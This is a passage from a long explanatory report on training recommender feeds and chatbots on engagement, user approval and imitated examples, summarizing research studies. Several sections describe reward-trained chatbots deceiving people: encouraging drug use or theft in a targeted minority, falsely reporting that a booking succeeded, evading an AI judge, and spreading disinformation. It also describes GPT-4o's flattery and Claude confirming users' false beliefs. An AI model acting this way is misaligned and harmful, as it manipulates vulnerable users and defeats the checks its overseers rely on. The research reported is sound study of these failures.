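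An example with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps. Suppose users press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value. If they press it on 7% of the notifications they click, then 70% of clicked notifications are unwanted and only 30% are valued. But people often click to find out what something is before rejecting it. If, because of this, they press the button on 20% of the unwanted notifications they click, the same 7% means that only 35% of clicked notifications are unwanted and 65% are valued.

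The real data, which covered three days of notifications to millions of users, gave a very similar result. A version of the model without this link estimated the chance of value after a click at 0.32, below the 0.5 that the researchers assumed before seeing any behaviour. With the link, the estimate was 0.65 for a click, 0.77 for watching a video, 0.93 for replying and 0.95 for lingering for more than 12 seconds. In the model, a long stay in the app was also stronger evidence of value when the notification had brought the user there than when they were already using it.

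These figures depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers fitted the model by assuming that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm did. They warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the estimates could reflect its success at attracting clicks rather than value. The anchor may also miss people who keep scrolling on impulse, since they never stop to press a button. The researchers checked whether the model's results made sense, for example whether a favorite counted for more than a click, and deliberately didn't judge it by engagement. They list stronger tests, such as whether the estimates predict what people say in surveys, but didn't run them in this paper.

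### The case for keeping engagement

Engagement is still hard to replace. Platforms collect it from everyone, while surveys reach a small fraction of users and posts. One platform at the workshop said that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated with the real answers at only about 0.2. Most platforms reported that no more than a few percent of users use the controls over what they see, apart from choosing whom to follow. Building a feed entirely from stated preferences takes users a lot of effort and loses the benefits of personalization, according to *Compass* (2026). Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that anyone who rejects engagement has to say what a feed should optimize instead.

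People use engagement-ranked feeds more. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. This is circular as evidence of value, because time spent is itself engagement. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a field experiment in which personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than bestseller lists did, though some gained much more than others. But economists usually estimate such benefits from people's choices, so this evidence also partly relies on revealed preference.

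A better argument is that bad content eventually drives users away. YouTube once lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it recovered and rose above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse, removing some of the ranking penalties on clickbait and other low-quality posts for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments used to decide whether to launch a change typically run for only one or two weeks, which would have given the wrong answer in both cases.

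Long-run retention seems a better proxy for what people value than clicks or minutes, because in the two-system model people decide whether to come back by deliberation rather than impulse. But retention is slow to measure and noisy, and habit can keep people returning to something they don't much value.

Surveys can improve a feed without replacing engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking users how well videos matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules. Meta trained a model to predict the survey answers and added its predictions to the ranking. In tests with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and retention improved. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, so the old ranking had not been the best way to get engagement. The survey asked about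 interest, though, and people can be very interested in videos they later regret watching.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Outside researchers have tested other ways of ranking feeds. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains that they often use browser extensions because platforms increasingly restrict access to their data. Most of these experiments measure political attitudes, which are only part of what matters to users, but they also show what happens to engagement when a feed optimizes for something else.

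For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week with far fewer of these posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and after a week with more of them, 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected time on X, reposts or likes. The differences in repost and like rates were in the direction unfavourable to a platform, however, so showing fewer of these posts may reduce engagement by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

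*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that feeds can also alter the preferences that engagement is supposed to reveal. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with no significant effect on well-being. Switching the algorithm off didn't move opinions back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect the algorithm's earlier influence, which also complicates the comparison in the Twitter audit.

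*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, compared five alternative rankings of what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and others added reliable news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. Taken together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, and testing ten main outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, but the result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

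Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking may not be the best available, even for its own business. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The ranking that added news produced the largest estimated reduction in polarization, 0.044 SD, and the largest decline in reported experience, 0.068 SD. With that ranking, time spent appeared to fall on Facebook and Reddit and rise on X, so whether it is an improvement depends on the measure and, for engagement, on the platform.

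## Chatbots trained or chosen by their users' reactions

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' reactions, those reactions shape the content itself, whereas a feed ranks posts that people have already written. The developer can use engagement, such as long conversations and return visits, or approval, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Which signal the developer picks matters, because people's choices don't simply reveal what they value. Even two measures of engagement can favour different replies.

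### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

An early large test comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) assumed that people keep talking when they find a reply interesting. The simplest version of their method counted a reply as engaging if the user answered it and as unengaging if the conversation stopped there. Because nobody had to rate the replies, the team could train a reward model on millions of them.

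The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest reward score. This method, best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 4, does not change the chatbot's network.

When the reward model was trained on 12 million labelled replies, conversations were 51% longer than without it. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 70%, but the largest in its detailed results is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

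The team also followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. It compared three reward models, each predicting a different aspect of the user's reaction. The table shows the change relative to a group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will answer the reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
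| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 new users in 100 would otherwise have returned on day 30, a 30% rise means that 13 did. The retention gains have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Even so, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. Asking for a different reply is a logged action, but it is close to an explicit rating of the first reply. Avoiding such requests hardly lengthened conversations.

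This fits the two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which impulse can lengthen a session but people decide whether to return by deliberating. Habit could also explain the returns, and the experiment didn't measure whether users were better off. The app sells entertainment, and the team treated engagement as the goal itself. Engagement also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. For example, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

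Chai's star ratings were less useful. The app requested them for 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Choosing replies likely to get four stars had no clear effect on conversation length, while choosing replies likely to get at least three stars made conversations about 10% longer. The low ratings seem to have been the most informative.

### Training on simulated approval

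Chai's method could only choose among replies that the chatbot was already likely to write. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when user feedback is used to train the chatbot itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot with safety training, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make the replies with the best feedback more likely and those with the worst less likely, then ran a new round with the updated chatbot.

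The simulated users gave feedback that a chatbot could exploit. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved if it supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told of the error, so the chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea. A chatbot that answered political questions learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

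Most people probably would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team ran versions of the therapy setting in which only some users, as few as 2%, did. The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and behaved normally with the rest.

Such a small group matters because a chatbot can score higher by treating its members differently. Suppose each user gives 1 point to a reply they like and 0 to any other, and that 98 users in 100 like sensible advice while 2 like encouragement. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an average of 0.98, and encouraging everyone earns 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by encouraging only those 2 and giving the rest sensible advice. In the experiment, the vulnerable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared when the descriptions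 left this out.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were poor at detecting the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training material. The team had an AI judge remove problematic conversations from the training data. This stopped the false reports of successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the judge was worse at detecting.

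The team also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded any reasoning. Such text doesn't necessarily reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent. But it might reassure a developer who read it to check for manipulation.

These users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of them approve of bad advice. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many real people give feedback like this. It does show that a model can learn to exploit even a small minority of users if something in the conversation identifies them. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

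### Competing for an audience

A language model can also write for people other than its user. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages at a time, 20 simulated people chose between them, and training made the majority's choice more likely. In the version of the training with the larger average gains, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

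The table gives results for that version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no improvement. An AI judge estimated how many messages contained each kind of falsehood.

| Setting | Model | Win rate | Falsehood | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
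| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figures, 7.5% more engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, are for Qwen's social media posts. The engagement figure is a win rate 7.5 points above an even split, and the disinformation figure is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The summary figures for sales and elections are harder to interpret because they pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another.

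El and Zou checked ten combinations of model and harm, with harms including disinformation, populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Nine got worse after training, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which decreased even as the posts became more popular.

Some false statements carried no penalty in this setup because the simulated customers compared the two pitches without seeing the original product listing and couldn't catch invented details. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the listing didn't mention silicone. A simulated reader also couldn't know that a post had changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80.

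Real people shared some of the simulated audience's preferences. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches by the original and trained Llama models, they chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time. This supports the claim that training made the pitches more appealing, but doesn't show that the false details were the reason.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was an unplanned test of these concerns on real users. According to OpenAI, the update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with several other changes, such as better use of memory from earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

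The company already used several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In an early assessment, it said the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If the weights change to 70% and 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71, even though the individual scores are the same.

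OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. The company relied on its favourable test and A/B results and released the model.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

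The testers' impression turned out to be the better signal. The A/B test was a weak check on the thumbs reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions. If people enjoy flattery, it raises both the training reward and the test result, so agreement between the two adds little confidence. The testers were at least looking for something other than immediate user approval. But one episode is not enough evidence that vague unease is usually more reliable than data, and OpenAI hasn't said how often testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine. Its explanation of the cause is also an after-the-fact assessment, and no published experiment removes only the thumbs reward.

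OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models earlier and announce even subtle updates. It still considers, among other things, whether users like an answer when setting rewards. It doesn't say how much weight it gives to that or to the usage patterns in its A/B tests, and it doesn't rule out favouring a model because people use it more.

### What people approve of in real conversations

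Feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, gives some idea of what users reward with a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations that could "disempower" someone by leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really theirs or to actions that go against their values. An automated system checked 1.5 million conversations for signs of this. The most common severe risk was to a person's beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

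In some of these conversations, Claude told people they really were the target of a surveillance plot. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote messages to a partner that the user apparently sent word for word. The users had often asked for these responses. Claude rarely made things up, and more often confirmed what the user already believed.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where there were signs that harm had occurred, ratings were still above average when people had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their value judgments or actions had been distorted.

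The difference probably comes from whether users had noticed the harm. The signs the system used to identify a distorted action often included the user's regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me", so low ratings in these cases are hardly surprising. Someone who has accepted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false and may be grateful, so approval can reward harm that the user doesn't recognize.

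These ratings can't show that disempowering replies caused the approval. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. The people who leave ratings also change over time. The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues point out that this could happen just because better models give people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about.

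A randomized comparison supports a causal link between chatbot sycophancy and users' attitudes. Cheng (2025) ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Approval and likely engagement were therefore both higher for the answers that were worse for repairing the relationship.

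Sharma and colleagues also tested an alternative to training on raw user approval, a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had the reward model choose among them. The share of disempowering choices changed little when the reward model had more answers to choose from. It therefore didn't favor these answers the way users apparently did, but it didn't meaningfully screen them out either. Sharma and colleagues recommend reward models that give explicit weight to people's ability to think and act for themselves. This is a research proposal, not a statement of Anthropic's policy on engagement.

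### Whether preference training causes sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them and training teaches models to give such answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of comparisons that Anthropic collected, in which raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews evidence that some kinds of sycophancy get stronger after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that Ouyang and colleagues used.

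Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three small models whose developers have released a copy from every stage of training. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic just before and just after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 53% → 48% | 61% → 64% | 51% → 45% |
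| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 92% → 92% | 80% → 82% | 85% → 92% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 77% → 74% | 84% → 88% | 75% → 74% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. The imitation stage also exposed the models to far more sycophantic text than preference training did, because it used 7 to 43 times as many examples.

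But Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a large increase at the same stage of OLMo 3's training. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly and then challenged its answers in 11 different ways, from "Are you sure?" to an insistence that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

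They also found that the preference labels did not favour agreement. Preferred and rejected answers each agreed with the user roughly 6% of the time. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. For about half of OLMo 3's preference data, every preferred answer came from a large model and every rejected answer from a very small one, on the assumption that the large model would usually write better answers. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when challenged. Training moved OLMo 3 towards the large model's general way of answering, including its tendency to give in. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels and retrained, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made little difference, which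 suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the data.

Both studies found that Tülu 3 gave in slightly less often after preference training, but they differ on how much this stage matters for OLMo 3. Much of that difference may come from the tests. Yang and colleagues used maths and medical questions, with rebuttals that grew more elaborate and eventually cited supposed sources, and OLMo 3 gave in most of the time even before preference training. In the other study's multiple-choice test, it gave in much less often before preference training, which left more room for an increase.

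In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and warn that these differences make studies hard to compare. None of the studies they reviewed asked people whether they found the answers sycophantic.

Even if the example answers matter most, preferences may still be part of the cause. Frontier models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers these small models learned from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also found that, in all three model families, preferred answers lay further than rejected ones along an internal direction they associate with sycophancy. So a model could learn to agree with users by imitating an earlier model that had learned it from people's preferences.

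These studies therefore weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. They provide much less evidence about training on users' reactions, because neither study trained a model on real users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came mostly from AI-written answers, chosen either by an AI judge or according to which model wrote them. GPT-4o was already a finished chatbot when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, and training on approval remains a plausible part of why it got worse.

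### Using reactions more carefully

A user's next message can be more informative than a rating. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages in a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most of these messages express no opinion. In a sample of 10,000, about 17% contained negative feedback, such as pointing out a mistake, and only 1% were clearly positive. Filtering left 186,000 usable examples.

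Their larger reward model picked the better answer 69.7% of the time on a test where the worse answer has a more attractive style, while the best of the eight conventional reward models they compared scored 62.8%. The team attributes this to real users complaining about long answers that turn out to be wrong.

Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team found and corrected 572 examples of this among 186,000. Without those corrections, a smaller version of the reward model favoured the proper refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, down from 90.4%. Anyone who uses such feedback therefore has to decide which reactions to count.

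Developers could also ask people for feedback later, once they know how things turned out. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, the traveller is happy with the false booking only until they reach the airport. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer at least one optional mode that they train and evaluate on delayed outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users could choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them like a coach. To avoid paternalism, the assistant would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

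Delayed feedback is much harder to train on. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds and refers to a conversation the company has on record. If someone is happier with a decision six months later, dozens of conversations may have contributed, along with friends, luck and other parts of that person's life. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and note that training tends to revert to whatever signal is plentiful.

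Waiting to ask for a rating also helps only if the person finds out what happened. The regretted messages in the Claude study would get a low rating a day later, and in many cases already did. But most users who had acted on false beliefs Claude had endorsed still held them at the end of the conversation, and would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again later.

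## Resemblance to good examples as evidence of competence

Developers who don't want to depend on users' reactions can fine-tune a system on example answers from experts. The argument for this is that competent people write in recognizable ways. A good lawyer backs each point with a case, and a good scientist says how much to trust a result, so a system that learns to write as they do should be competent too.

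The argument has two premises: people who write like experts usually are experts, and a system that learns to write like an expert also acquires the competence. Even if the first were true of every human writer, the second could be false of a machine, which might learn only the style, as an actor can learn to sound like a surgeon without being able to operate.

### Why style was informative

The usual explanation for the first premise is costly signalling, which the economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) applied to hiring. An employer can't see ability directly but can see things that take effort to produce. If those things take able people less effort, able people will produce more of them, and the employer can infer ability from them even if they have no other use.

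Suppose a carefully tailored application raises a freelancer's expected earnings by $10. Writing it takes $5 worth of a capable freelancer's time and $15 worth of a weaker one's. Only the capable freelancer writes one, so the employer can treat it as evidence of competence. If a program can write the same application for either of them for a few cents, both send one, and the employer learns nothing about their competence from it, even though the text may be as good as before.

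### What happened when polish became cheap

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested this with data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether they showed that the freelancer had read and understood the job. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release with the last four months of the data. The dollar figures are the price cuts that would have improved a freelancer's chances as much as the higher score did.

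| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Value of one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |

The fall is steeper per point because scores became more spread out. Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer's proposals scored higher when they took longer to write, and higher scores predicted successful completion of the job. Afterwards, scores no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

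Even before ChatGPT, employers didn't measurably value general polish, such as clean English, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills, once they could see how well the proposal fitted the job. A freelancer can polish one letter and send it to every employer. The first premise therefore held for tailoring the proposal to the job, which took fresh effort each time.

To estimate what employers lose without the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The ability scores are also estimates, inferred from freelancers' prices and effort.

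Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined how employers on the same site behaved after April 2023, when some paying members got a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. Employers gave more weight to freelancers' work history, which may hurt newcomers. However, overall hiring, wages and job completion did not detectably change over the following five months, so employers may have found a reasonable substitute for the lost signal.

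Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem in science in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints, manuscripts that researchers post before peer review, and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which ones were written using a language model. Depending on the archive, researchers who began using language models then posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts than similar researchers who didn't.

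The team measured the complexity of the writing from sentence and word length, then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without a language model, but a lower chance among papers written with one. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

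Costly signalling predicts that the link will disappear, but not that it will reverse. Perhaps authors with weaker results leave more of the writing to the model. The detection method may also contribute, since it tends to miss authors who heavily edit the model's text, so the authors it detects mostly accepted what the model wrote. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to show causation, and publication within at most 18 months is only a rough measure of a paper's quality.

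These studies are about people using language models, but they also matter for training. An expert style was evidence of competence among writers who had to work to develop it. Most example answers now come from other language models, so their expert style is much weaker evidence that the content is good.

### What training on examples rewards

Even if every example came from a real expert, the second premise could fail because of how fine-tuning works. Training goes through the example answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, much as in the training of a reward model, and the total is

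$$\text{penalty} = -\sum_t \log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{everything before it})$$

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which three state the facts (a name, a year and an amount) and 97 are ordinary wording. Before learning the style or the facts, a model might give each ordinary token a probability of 0.5 and each factual one 0.01, for a total penalty of about 81. If learning the style raises the probability of each ordinary token to 0.9, the penalty drops to 24. If learning the facts then raises each factual token to 0.9 as well, the penalty drops to 10.5. Style accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, although an answer with the wrong name, year and amount may be worthless.

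Training does push the model to learn facts, because in the style-only model each factual token has a loss of 4.6, compared with only 0.1 for each ordinary token. But a particular year may appear in only one of a few thousand examples, while nearly all of them teach the style, so the model gets plenty of practice at the style and very little at any single fact.

The penalty also doesn't depend on what the model would have written instead. If the example gives the year as 1852 and the model gave that a probability of 1%, the penalty is the same whether the model's most likely answer was 1853 or something absurd. A true statement worded differently from the example can receive as large a penalty as a false one.

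The second premise still has some merit. A model has to be able to add to predict the last digits of sums it has never seen, so good enough imitation requires some competence. Language models got most of their abilities by predicting text. How much competence a model gains from imitation in fine-tuning depends on how much it already knows and on the number and kind of examples.

### Imitating ChatGPT

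In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's own. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked these results in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data.

About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On factual questions from a standard test, ChatGPT got 31% right, and the table shows the scores of two imitators.

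| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| A broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

Training on the broad mix made the models worse at these questions, even though their answers impressed the crowd workers. With more imitation data, the models' style moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13% of the time, compared with 50% for an imitator trained on 20 million tokens and 81% for one trained on 150 million. When ChatGPT answered a second time, it used a list again 83% of the time. The imitators picked up the authoritative tone even sooner. GPT-4, acting as judge, found it in 57% of the original model's answers and in 99% after the smallest amount of training. The crowd workers' ratings soon stopped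 rising, and factual accuracy didn't improve.

In one example, ChatGPT and an imitator both explained a technical point about reinforcement learning with an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject had little chance of noticing the errors. The later section on length, formatting and tone covers raters' general taste for this kind of presentation.

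The experiment also showed that imitation can teach more than style, since training on 6,000 narrower examples improved factual accuracy. Larger models did better throughout. The broad data failed because it was small compared with ChatGPT's training data and spread over too many subjects.

Imitation has since done much better in reasoning. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them problems with full working, and kept only working that led to a correct answer. A model with 32 billion parameters then solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead. The copied material included the steps, a program could check most of the answers, and the smaller models already knew a good deal of mathematics. Training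 on most of the conversations used in 2023 had none of these advantages.

### How much fine-tuning can teach

A common explanation for these results is that fine-tuning brings out abilities the model already has. Zhou, Liu and colleagues called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during its initial training on ordinary text, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and manner to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model. Human raters judged its answers to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons.

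As the imitation models showed, such ratings can't separate competence from style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) instead compared models before and after fine-tuning by going through answers token by token. At most positions, both versions of a model ranked the same next token first. The changes were concentrated in stylistic tokens, such as transitions and safety disclaimers. This supports the hypothesis, but counting tokens can understate a change. In the 100-token example, correcting all the facts would change only three tokens.

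*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, is a more direct test because it uses tasks with right answers. A handful of examples was enough to give a model the right style for mathematics problems, but its accuracy kept improving with more examples. With suitable further training, models also became better at using knowledge that was absent from their pretraining.

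So the hypothesis seems right that models can learn style from very few examples, but too strong as a claim about everything fine-tuning can do. This makes style a poor sign of progress, because models learn it first and it looks much the same whether or not they go on to improve in other ways.

### The form of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and other models can learn from these traces. Li, Cao and colleagues found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) that the structure of the traces mattered more than the content of the steps. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 17,000 traces raised its score on a mathematics competition by 40 percentage points, to 56.7%. Training on traces that ended in wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more.

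This doesn't show that content is irrelevant, because a trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly sound steps. "Form" here also includes trying an approach, checking it and going back, as well as the manner of speaking. A model that picks up those habits can make better use of the mathematics it already knows, so learning the form did bring competence, or at least release what was already there.

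*Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a stricter experiment with small models that learned to solve puzzles such as finding a path through a maze. A program could check every step of their reasoning traces as well as the answer. Models trained only on correct traces often reached correct answers through invalid steps. Models trained on traces unrelated to their puzzles did about as well, and in some cases better. Results from small models trained on mazes may be weak evidence about large ones, but they are a reason not to treat tidy reasoning as proof that a model used it to reach its answer.

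### Citations to cases that don't exist

Invented legal citations are a clear example of form without content. A citation has a strict format, with the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model can learn from examples what belongs in each place, but it can't determine from the format whether a particular case exists.

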